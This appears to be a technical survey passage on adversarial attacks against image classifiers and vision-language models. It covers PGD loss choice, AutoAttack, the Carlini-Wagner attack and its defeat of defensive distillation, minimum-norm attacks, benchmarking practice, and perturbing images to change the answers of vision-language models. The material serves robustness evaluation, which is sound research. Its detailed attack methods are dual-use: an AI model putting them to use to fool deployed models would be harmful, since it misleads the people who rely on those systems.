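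Durgule also compared this second network with one trained at a budget of 0.1. Under attacks with a budget of 0.1, the two networks had similar average final losses (0.440 and 0.388) and similar robust accuracies (75.26% and 72.98%). At a budget of 0.2, their robust accuracies were 68.24% and 8.35%. The comparison mainly shows that a loss curve at one budget is a poor guide to robustness at another, though Durgule concludes more broadly that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness.

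### Choosing the loss

More steps cannot help if the loss points the attack in the wrong direction. PGD normally maximises the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class and p_y is its probability. When the model is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so all the weights are close to 0. A tiny gradient would not matter in exact arithmetic, because the L∞ attack uses only its sign. But computers store numbers with limited precision. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways in which this can make the computed gradient inaccurate.

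Rounding can remove part of the gradient. Suppose a model has two classes and the correct logit is 20 higher than the other. The wrong class then has a probability of about 0.000000002, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability of the correct class, p_y, to exactly 1. This makes p_y − 1 equal to 0, so the gradient loses the part that would lower the correct logit, and the attack follows only the part that raises the wrong one. Underflow can remove the rest. If the gap between the logits exceeds about 104, the probability of the wrong class is too small for a 32-bit number and also becomes 0. The whole gradient is then zero, and the attack does not move.

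A model can have large logits without being robust. Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the model far more confident. Croce and Hein showed that large logits can weaken an attack, using a CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy only to 79.67%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 40.22%. Almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective. Yu and colleagues similarly propose dividing the logits by the gap between the two highest before computing the loss.

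Another solution is to use a margin loss, which compares logits directly and so avoids the exponentials. The version by Carlini and Wagner is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one:

CW = max z_i − z_y, over the wrong classes i

It is positive exactly when the model's answer is wrong. It still grows with the scale of the logits, however, so extreme scaling could cause trouble here too. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which Croce and Hein introduced, removes this dependence by dividing by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

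DLR = (max z_i − z_y) / (z_first − z_third)

For the cat picture with logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship, the CW loss is 1 − 3 = −2 and the DLR loss is −2/3. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes the CW loss to −20 but leaves the DLR loss at −2/3. After the perturbation that moves the logits to 1.5, 2 and 0, the CW loss is 0.5 and the DLR loss is 0.25. Both are positive because the model now classifies the picture as a dog.

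Cross-entropy has a second weakness, which affects even models with usable gradients. A higher loss does not guarantee a wrong answer, because the probability taken from the correct class may spread over several wrong ones. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example from a ten-class model. One perturbation lowered the correct class to 30% and raised the loss to 1.196, but the attack failed because the most likely wrong class reached only 20%. Another left the correct class at 35%, with a lower loss of 1.057, but succeeded because it raised one wrong class to 57%. They found such cases for 1.5% to 3% of images.

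Their own attack, SDM, first lowers the probability of the correct class and then lowers those of the competing wrong classes one after another, so that a single wrong class can become the most probable. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD attacks, SDM succeeded on 58.79% of images, compared with 57.28% for Auto-PGD and 56.55% for PGD. Each attack used 500 steps in total. SDM's advantage over PGD was larger on a network trained with a different method, MART, where SDM succeeded on 54.43% of images and PGD on 48.47%. Most of that gain seems to come from the choice of loss, since an attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss reached 53.70% on the same network.

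Cross-entropy may still be a good way to begin. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, tried switching losses within Auto-PGD. The table gives robust accuracies at a budget of 8/255 for two networks of the same design, and the running time on the CIFAR-10 network:

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
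| Cross-entropy | 70.28% | 44.06% | 272 |
| DLR first, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 43.01% | 274 |
| DLR | 68.23% | 39.59% | 276 |
| Cross-entropy first, then DLR | 67.67% | 39.00% | 276 |
| The same, with extra opening steps | 67.44% | 38.94% | 275 |
| Targeted DLR, several target classes | 67.29% | 38.81% | 1,938 |

The extra opening steps push each image away from a low-ranked class. With them, a single untargeted attack came within 0.15 points of the targeted one and took about a seventh of the time. The choice of loss matters more on CIFAR-100, where an attack on the correct class can spread the probability over 100 classes. Using cross-entropy alone there overstated the network's robustness by more than five points.

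These results count against the claim that PGD represents all first-order attacks. An attack on the DLR loss also uses only gradients, but it can give a very different robust accuracy. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network whose designers had replaced the usual training loss. Its accuracy was 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% with targeted DLR. A second network from the same designers, which also used adversarial training, fell from 57.07% to 43.50%.

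The claim holds up much better for the kind of network that Mądry and colleagues studied. On their CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under Auto-PGD was 44.75% with cross-entropy and 44.28% with targeted DLR. PGD may therefore find nearly the highest cross-entropy loss that gradients can reach and still miss many inputs that the network misclassifies.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that testers would not have to choose a step size or a loss for each model. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

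1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, untargeted, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss. It takes 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image.
3. A targeted version of the fast adaptive boundary (FAB) attack, also with nine target classes and 100 steps for each. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. It treats the boundary between the correct class and the target as flat near the current image and moves towards it.
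4. Square Attack, which changes the image at random in square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses the model's output scores but no gradients, and queries the model up to 5,000 times.

Croce and colleagues explain that each attack runs only on the images for which all the previous attacks failed. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail.

The second and third attacks are targeted, even though any misclassification counts as a success. An untargeted margin loss pushes the input toward whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, which may not be the easiest one to reach. Targeting nine classes in turn avoids this problem. In 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Croce and Hein found that targeted DLR gave a lower robust accuracy than untargeted DLR with five random restarts. For one model, robust accuracy fell from 48.41%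 to 35.93%.

The four attacks also compensate for one another's weaknesses. For each attack, Croce and Hein found the model on which it fell furthest short of the best attack. The gap was 89 percentage points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for Auto-PGD with targeted DLR. Even the most reliable attack can miss errors that a weaker one finds. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, both versions of Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 90.57%, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 88.56%.

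AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 defended models, and the gap was more than 10 points for 13 of them. For the other model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from an attack that used much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. AutoAttack remains in use, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes the same four attacks and step-size rules.

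AutoAttack's results are meaningful only for certain kinds of model. Croce and colleagues restrict RobustBench to models that meet three conditions:

- The gradient with respect to the input is generally not zero. A model that rounds its inputs to a few levels breaks this condition, because a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output.
- The same input always produces the same output. If the model adds random noise, each gradient is only a noisy estimate, and an image that fools the model once may not do so again.
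- The model does not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image. Computing gradients through such a procedure is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Croce and Hein offer a modified version of AutoAttack for models with random components. It averages 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD and leaves out FAB, whose adversarial images lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can return them to the correct class. The DLR formula requires at least three classes, and its targeted version requires at least four.

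Croce and Hein present AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, as the minimum test for a new defence. Its settings are fixed and public, so a defence can withstand all four attacks without being robust. A convincing evaluation therefore also needs an adaptive attack designed for that defence.

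## Finding the smallest perturbation with the Carlini-Wagner attack

The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer, rather than setting a fixed limit on its size. Szegedy and colleagues first tackled this problem with L-BFGS. Like them, Carlini and Wagner minimised a distance plus a penalty, but they compared many penalties and optimisation methods and kept the best combination. They built the attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that had stopped every earlier attack, and later adapted it to speech recognisers.

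### The distance and the penalty

For a target class t, the L2 version of the attack solves:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

f(x + δ) = max(max z_i − z_t, −κ), where the inner maximum runs over all classes i except t

The penalty f measures how far the target's logit lies behind the highest of the others. The constant c sets the weight of the penalty, so a larger c puts more emphasis on getting the wrong answer. The confidence margin κ sets how far the target must lead before the penalty stops falling. Take the cat picture with logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship, and let dog be the target:

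| Logits for cat, dog, ship | Dog's lead | Penalty, κ = 0 | Penalty, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.2, 1.6, 0 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1.5, 2, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1, 2.4, 0 | 1.4 | 0 | −1 |

With κ = 0, the penalty reaches its minimum as soon as dog's score equals cat's. Its gradient is then zero, so only the distance term moves the image, bringing it back towards the original until the penalty starts to rise again. The attack therefore settles at the decision boundary. With κ = 1, it settles where dog's score is 1 higher than cat's. An untargeted version penalises the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class.

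Carlini and Wagner chose this penalty after testing seven on MNIST. With random target classes, the margin between logits gave an average L2 perturbation of 3.47, against 4.35 for cross-entropy. When the margin was computed on probabilities instead, the attack succeeded only 44% of the time.

Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the constant c. Near the original image, the target's probability is close to zero and barely changes when the image changes slightly, so a penalty based on probabilities needs a very large c to move the image. For one such penalty, the average c was about a million. As the image approaches the boundary, the gradient grows by a factor of several hundred thousand, and with c that large, the penalty then outweighs the distance term. The target's logit changes almost linearly along the same path, so a single value of c works throughout.

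### Keeping pixels valid and choosing c

To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, the attack replaces each one with a function of a new variable w:

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The hyperbolic tangent always lies between −1 and 1, so every w gives a valid pixel and the optimiser can change w freely. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5, w = 1 gives 0.88 and w = 3 gives 0.998. Clipping the pixels after each step can disrupt optimisers that build on their previous steps, while clipping inside the objective creates flat regions where the gradient is zero. In practice, the choice between these three methods mattered less than the choice of penalty. With the logit margin, the average perturbation was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective.

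The attack minimises the objective with Adam, a common optimiser that adapts each variable's step size to its recent gradients. Ordinary gradient descent found equally good perturbations but took much longer.

A simple example shows why c matters. Suppose the penalty starts at 2 and falls by 4 for every unit of L2 distance r, so that the objective is r² + c · max(2 − 4r, 0). With c = 0.1, the minimum is at r = 0.2, where the penalty is still 1.2 and the attack fails. For c = 0.25 and above, the minimum is at r = 0.5, where the penalty first reaches zero. A very large c does no harm in this example because there is only one direction to move in, but in a real network it makes the first steps follow the steepest route towards the target class, which may not lead to the nearest point on the boundary.

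On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but with larger perturbations. The smallest c that worked gave a perturbation within 5% of the best for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%. The attack therefore searches for this value by binary search, rerunning the optimiser for each c it tries. No single value would suit every image. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found that the best c for MNIST images ranged from about 0.0005 to 32.

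The final step rounds each pixel to one of the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. The perturbations are so small that rounding can undo them. If it does, the attack adjusts one pixel at a time until the model gives the wrong answer again, which worked every time in Carlini and Wagner's tests.

### The L0 and L∞ versions

An L0 attack minimizes the number of changed pixels, which gradient descent cannot do directly because each pixel is either changed or unchanged. The L0 version first runs the L2 attack with every pixel free to change. It then multiplies each pixel's change by its gradient to estimate how much that pixel contributed, and fixes the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value. It repeats these steps until the L2 attack fails, then returns the last successful adversarial example.

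The L∞ norm causes a different problem, because it depends only on the largest change. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the norm penalises only the first. Gradient descent can then shrink the first while the second grows, and the two can keep alternating as the largest change. The L∞ version of the attack penalises every change above a threshold τ by the amount of the excess. Whenever all the changes are below τ, it lowers τ by 10% and runs again.

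### Breaking defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues had proposed defensive distillation as a way to make any classifier more robust by retraining it. The method uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before computing the probabilities. A high temperature evens the probabilities out. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
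2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities as soft labels. A handwritten 7 might get 80% for 7 and 20% for 1.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at T = 100.
4. Classify new images with the second network at T = 1.

During training, the second network must produce logits about 100 times larger than usual to make up for the division. To get the probabilities that logits of 3, 1 and 0 normally give, it needs logits of 300, 100 and 0. At T = 1 the logits are no longer divided, and the gap of 200 between cat and dog is far larger than the gap of about 104 at which the gradient underflows to zero. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, a companion paper, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured this growth on MNIST. The absolute values of a network's logits added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it.

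The original evaluation used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which uses gradients to pick the most influential pixels and turns them fully on or off. Distillation cut its success rate from 95% to 0.5%, because this version of JSMA took its gradients from the probabilities. L-BFGS and DeepFool, another attack that looks for small perturbations, failed for the same reason.

A version of JSMA that used logits also failed, because it gave equal weight to every class. It would reject a pixel that raised the target's logit by 10 if the pixel also raised the least likely class's logit by 15, even though that class had no chance of being predicted. Larger logits made this flaw worse. The Carlini-Wagner penalty avoids it by comparing the target's logit only with the largest logit among the other classes.

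Carlini and Wagner got JSMA working again on distilled networks with a few small changes. They divided the logits by 100 before the softmax, took gradients from the resulting probabilities and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels, so distillation had added no robustness against it. Dividing the logits by 100 did not make FGSM work, and they could not explain why.

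The full Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every image under all three norms. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the average L2 perturbation needed.

Carlini and Wagner then defeated defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They attacked an ordinary MNIST network with a large κ and tried the resulting images on a distilled one. Nearly all of the images transferred at κ = 40, while κ = 20 was enough for transfer between two ordinary networks. Defensive distillation is therefore a classic case of gradient masking.

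### How small the perturbations were

The table gives the average perturbation for a randomly chosen target class. The attack succeeded every time. The ImageNet model was an ordinary Inception v3.

| Norm | MNIST | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, distilled | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, pixels | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 | 410 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.006 |

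Distillation increased the L2 and L∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10 by more than three quarters, so Carlini and Wagner's conclusion that it adds almost no value understates its effect there. The perturbations were still small. An L∞ perturbation of 0.023 is about 6 of 255 brightness steps, less than the usual budget of 8. With the easiest target class for each image, the average L2 perturbation on the distilled network was 0.36, also below the usual budget of 0.5.

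The ImageNet perturbations were tiny. An Inception v3 image has about 268,000 values, so an L2 length of 0.96 spread evenly would change each value by less than half a brightness step. Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could give an image any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one step. Their average perturbations were that small only for untargeted attacks, which needed an L∞ perturbation of 0.004, or about one step. Attacks aimed at a random class needed 1.5 steps on average, and those aimed at the least likely class needed 2.6. FGSM also needed only 0.004 for an untargeted attack, so the invisible change is better evidence of Inception v3's fragility than of the new attack's strength.

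The attack's advantage was clearest under the L0 and L2 norms, where Carlini and Wagner reported perturbations two to ten times smaller than those from the best earlier attacks. Under L∞, the basic iterative method did about as well. For the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, it found smaller perturbations, averaging 0.0078 compared with 0.0092 for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

### From single figures to curves

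A robustness-perturbation curve plots a model's robust accuracy against the budget, and one run of a smallest-perturbation attack is enough to draw it. Rony and colleagues drew such curves for two defended CIFAR-10 models, keeping the smallest perturbation that any of three L2 attacks found for each image:

| Model | Clean | L2 0.5 | L2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' model | 87.3% | 56.1% | 24.4% |
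| Rony and colleagues' model | 89.0% | 67.6% | 39.9% |

The second model does better at both budgets. But Mądry and colleagues trained theirs against L∞ attacks, which puts it at a disadvantage in an L2 test.

A curve is most useful when nobody has chosen a budget, or when the ranking of two models may change as the budget grows. If only one budget matters, a fixed-budget attack usually takes less compute. Rony and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with nine values of c and up to 10,000 steps for each, and attacking 1,000 ImageNet images took more than 35 hours, which is also far too slow for training.

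### Faster attacks

DeepFool, which preceded the Carlini-Wagner attack, treats the model as linear near the current image, moves the image to the nearest estimated decision boundary, and repeats until the predicted class changes. For a linear classifier, the first step is exact, and its L2 length is the score divided by the L2 norm of the gradient. The earlier classifier with 3,072 inputs, weights of ±0.02 and a score of 1.0 needs an L2 perturbation of 1.0/1.11, or 0.90. Under L∞, the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so the perturbation is about 4/255.

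The decoupled direction and norm (DDN) attack of Rony and colleagues does not use c. At each step, it moves a set distance along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. If the current image is already adversarial, the attack reduces the target L2 length by 5%; otherwise, it increases it by 5%. It then rescales the perturbation to that length. The image crosses back and forth over the decision boundary as the steps get smaller, and the attack keeps the smallest perturbation that worked.

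Rony and colleagues compared the three attacks on 1,000 images per dataset. The figures are average L2 perturbations for successful untargeted attacks:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Time on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, up to 90,000 steps | 1.40 | 0.154 | 0.469 | 35 hours |
| DeepFool, up to 100 steps | 1.97 | 0.180 | 0.380 | not given |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.46 | 0.150 | 0.383 | 10 minutes |
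| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.42 | 0.148 | 0.362 | 99 minutes |

DDN matched or beat the Carlini-Wagner attack except on MNIST, where it came within 5% in 100 steps. DeepFool failed on a quarter of the MNIST images, though it looks competitive on ImageNet. Averages over successful attacks leave out such failures, and DeepFool's weakness is clearer at a fixed budget. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with an L2 budget of 0.5, DeepFool reduced accuracy to 38.3%, while the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced it to 0.2% and DDN to 0.1%.

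The comparison also reverses the order of the 2016 results, in which Carlini and Wagner reported an average of 0.91 for DeepFool on Inception v3 and 0.32 for their own attack. Each team used its own version of at least one attack, so differences in the code may explain part of the discrepancy.

FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, needs few steps, but each one takes a fairly large amount of computation. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced the fast minimum-norm (FMN) attack, which extends DDN's approach to the L0, L1 and L∞ norms. Until FMN finds an adversarial image, it sets the budget with a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, much as DeepFool does. After that, it shrinks or expands the budget by ever smaller percentages. FMN projects the perturbation onto the budget only when the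 perturbation is too large, whereas DDN always rescales it to match the budget. Pintor and colleagues argue that constant rescaling hampers the search under other norms, especially those that favour changing only a few pixels.

### Comparing the attacks fairly

For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each one 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They scored each implementation by how close its curve came to a reference curve, built from the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. A score of 100 means the attack always matched the reference. The table shows the best implementation of each L2 attack on three CIFAR-10 models. The last model has an activation function that makes its gradients unreliable.

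| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained | Unreliable gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.0 | 95.5 | 79.0 |
| DeepFool | 67.2 | 50.0 | 1.2 |
| DDN | 98.0 | 96.6 | 83.2 |
| FAB | 96.9 | 95.6 | 50.0 |
| FMN | 97.6 | 96.4 | 83.7 |
| Auto-PGD | 97.9 | 96.0 | 95.8 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack was close to the best on the first two models, even though the allowance cut it to a small fraction of its usual number of steps. Its L∞ version did much worse, ranking among the five weakest L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. Auto-PGD did well, although it needs a fixed perturbation budget. Cinà and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per image, doubling or halving the budget at first and then narrowing the range. With this search, a fixed-budget attack can also produce a good curve.

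The software library mattered as much as the attack. On the undefended model, the Carlini-Wagner attack scored 96.0 in one library and 65.3 in another. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report a larger gap for Auto-PGD, whose score fell from 90.9 to 26 when they switched libraries. Reports of robust accuracy should therefore name the implementation as well as the attack.

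### Ensembles of smallest-perturbation attacks

No attack in AttackBench matched the reference curve on every model, which suggests combining several. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) does this, starting with seven attacks that include FMN, DDN and a version of Auto-PGD that adjusts its own budget. A greedy algorithm then divided 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image among the attacks. At each step it chose the addition that gained the most per pass on 17 defended models, and it never chose DDN.

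The team tested the resulting ensembles on 13 other models from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With 12,000 passes, the ensembles were at least as strong as AutoAttack on this many of the 13:

| Norm | Over the whole curve | At the usual budget |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 | 10 |
| L2 | 12 | 13 |
| L∞ | 10 | 5 |

The gain was largest under L2, where the ensemble lowered robust accuracy at the usual budget by a further 1.5 points on average. Under L∞, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at the usual budget, by 0.2 points on average, and used at most 6,691 passes per image. A tester who wants one L∞ figure therefore has little reason to switch.

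The argument for comparing whole curves is that model rankings change substantially with the budget. At an L2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 model kept 70.3% accuracy and another, trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together, kept 58.9%. Their curves cross at larger budgets, and the second model scores slightly higher over the full range. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. However, their overall score weights all budgets equally, including those large enough to make the perturbation clearly visible. Ranking changes at those budgets may matter little to someone concerned with small perturbations.

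All seven attacks rely on gradients, so the ensembles can make a model that hides its gradients look more robust than it is. AutoAttack partly protects against this by including Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

For models with usable gradients, the ensembles let a tester reject some defences early. Extra passes can only lower a model's curve, so if a new defence's curve after 4,000 passes already lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, the remaining 8,000 passes are unnecessary.

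## Measuring the attacks on image models

An attack produces a set of perturbed images, some of which fool the model. A tester has to make several decisions to turn these images into a number that others can compare, and careful testers can decide differently.

### Which images count

The tester first runs the model on the unperturbed test images. Any image the model misclassifies counts as an error without an attack, because a perturbation of zero is within every budget. The tester then attacks only the remaining images, but still divides by the total number of test images to compute robust accuracy.

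Many papers report an attack success rate instead. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, define it as the share of initially correct images that the model gets wrong after the attack. Images that the model got wrong from the start drop out of the calculation. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders, as in this invented test on 1,000 images:

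| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 900 | 700 |
| Right after the attack | 450 | 420 |
| Robust accuracy | 45% | 42% |
| Attack success rate | 50% | 40% |
| Wrong after the attack, of all 1,000 | 55% | 58% |

Model A is right more often under attack, yet the attack succeeds against it more often, because there were more correct answers for the attack to change. A low success rate can therefore make an inaccurate model look better than it is. A tester who reports the last row as the success rate is also counting mistakes the model would have made without the attack. Readers can convert the success rate into accuracy under attack by multiplying clean accuracy by the share of attacks that failed (for model A, 90% × 50% = 45%), but only if the report gives the clean accuracy.

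For some datasets, Zimmerli and colleagues had only the altered images, so they estimated the success rate from the fall in overall accuracy. They checked this method on 684 combinations of model and attack for which they also had the originals. The estimate was 3.1 points too low on average, because altering an image sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. Recording the result for each image avoids this error.

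The number of test images also limits how precisely accuracy can be measured. For a measured accuracy of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 1 percentage point with 10,000 images, 3 points with 1,000, 4 points with 500 and 10 points with 100. Attacks on large models are slow, so the tests of vision-language models described below used at most 1,000 images per dataset, and one used 25.

A report should also state:

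- the norm and the budget, including the scale of the pixel values
- the attack, its software implementation and its loss
- the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts
- whether the attack was targeted, and how the tester chose the targets
- the numerical precision of the gradients
- for models that write text, the rule that decides whether an answer is right.

RobustBench notes that seven of the 99 entries in its main CIFAR-10 ranking use a budget of 0.031, about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255, a small difference that is easy to miss. It also lists the lowest robust accuracy found for each model. For one defended model, robust accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack and fell to 64.20% when a transfer attack was added.

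### Undefended classifiers

The last entry in the same ranking is a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 without any defence. It classifies 94.78% of the unperturbed test images correctly, but AutoAttack at 8/255 reduces its accuracy to 0.0%.

A score of zero also means the budget is too large to distinguish one undefended model from another. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack needed a perturbation of only about 3/255 on average, even for a randomly chosen target class. To compare undefended models, a tester needs smaller budgets or an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation.

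ImageNet classifiers do little better. The multi-step attack of Kurakin and colleagues reduced Inception v3 to 1.8% accuracy at a bound of 8/255. The attack targeted the class the model rated least likely, so an untargeted attack would probably have reduced accuracy further.

Inception v3 is old, and developers now often start from a backbone, a large vision network already trained on a huge collection of images, and add a small part for their own task. CLIP, for example, learned to match images with their captions, and DINOv2 learned from images without labels. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) tested detectors of fake images built on three backbones: CLIP, DINOv2 and Swin. Against the DINOv2 detectors, even white-box PGD never succeeded more than 62% of the time. The paper attributes this to DINOv2's stable features and a smoother loss surface. But PGD can fail for other reasons, such as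 a poor choice of loss, so the result is weak evidence that DINOv2 is robust.

A larger backbone is not necessarily more robust. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) used three sizes of DINOv2 to detect defects in photographs of manufactured goods, and attacked each with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The smallest version, with 22 million parameters, was the best at separating defective items from sound ones under attack, and the versions with 86 million and 304 million parameters scored 6 to 13 points lower. All three used the same defence, and the smallest DINOv2 also tends to do best at this task without an attack, so the result may not apply to ordinary classification.

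### Does more training data help?

To test whether training on more images makes a model robust, Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their attacks shifted colours, laid geometric patterns over the picture, altered objects, and added noise or an artistic style, while keeping the subject recognisable to people. The attacks did not use gradients or a norm bound.

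Taken alone, a tenfold increase in training data went with a fall of 3.2 points in the attack success rate. A tenfold increase in model size went with a fall of 13.4 points. But larger models usually have larger training sets (the correlation was 0.59), so the team fitted both factors together:

success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(images) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters)

On this estimate, using ten times as much data with the same model size lowers the success rate by less than half a point. Going from 1.2 million images to 22 billion would lower it by about 2 points. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest success rate, 10.3%, although it was trained on only 142 million images. Two models trained on about 155 times as many had rates almost as low. The team suggests that DINOv2's carefully selected training images explain its low rate, but the models also differ in design and training method, and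 36 models are too few to separate these influences.

The study supports only the conclusion that more data alone brought little robustness to visible changes of these kinds. The team left gradient-based attacks to future work. The best evidence on those attacks comes from CLIP. Its original version was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, yet it has almost no resistance to them when it serves as the image encoder for a language model.

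### How the attack reaches a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes an image and a written prompt and produces text. An image encoder, often CLIP, turns the image into a list of vectors. A small projection layer converts these vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them along with the prompt and generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Every stage from the pixels to the token probabilities is differentiable, so an attacker with the weights can compute how each pixel affects the answer.

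The usual loss is the cross-entropy of a whole sentence. For an image x, a prompt p and a reference answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, it is:

L = −Σ log P(y_t | y₁ … y_{t−1}, x + δ, p), summed over t = 1 to T

Suppose the right answer is "red bus", and the model gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and then "bus" 0.9. The loss is 0.22 + 0.11 = 0.33. If a perturbation lowers the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.5, the loss rises to 2.30. An untargeted attack raises the loss of the right answer, and a targeted attack lowers the loss of a sentence the attacker chose. Both attacks backpropagate the loss through the language model, the projection layer and the encoder to the pixels. The pixel update and the projection back into the norm bound are the same as in PGD on a classifier.

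As with a classifier, a higher loss does not guarantee a wrong reply. A perturbation that makes "red bus" unlikely may lead the model to output "a bus on a street", which is still correct.

The attacker can also leave out the language model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) computes gradients through the image encoder only. Its untargeted attack moves the encoder's output as far as possible from its output for the original image. This attack must start from a tiny amount of noise, because the distance and its gradient are both zero at the original image. The targeted attack moves the output towards the encoder's output for a second image. Neither attack needs a prompt or a reference answer. Both also need less computation than attacking the whole model, since the encoders held only 1.6% to 18% of the parameters of the four models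 tested.

At a budget of 0.05, about 13/255, the untargeted attack changed the description of the picture in 93% to 99.8% of cases, as judged by another language model. The targeted attack succeeded in 41% of cases on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust to targeted attacks. However, they ran only 50 steps, and quadrupling the budget did not raise the success rate on that model, which suggests that the attack used the budget poorly.

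Researchers have not settled which loss works best. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on the text loss with attacks on internal features, giving each 1,000 steps and a budget between 0.002 and 0.005, or about 0.5 to 1.25 brightness steps. Their own attack pushes the features of both the encoder and the language model away from their original values and towards directions that the next layer almost erases. It outperformed the strongest alternative on all three models tested. On Qwen2.5-VL, it lowered the similarity in meaning between the original and attacked descriptions by a further 8% to 20%, but on Gemma 3 the gain was at most 0.8%. A tester who tries only the text loss may therefore overestimate a model's robustness.

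### Captioning and question answering under attack

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) ran white-box attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that joins CLIP to a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 500 images per dataset and two versions of the attack. The single attack used 100 steps of Auto-PGD against one reference answer, in 16-bit arithmetic. The ensemble attack used several reference answers for each image, followed by a second round in more precise 32-bit arithmetic on the images where the first round had failed.

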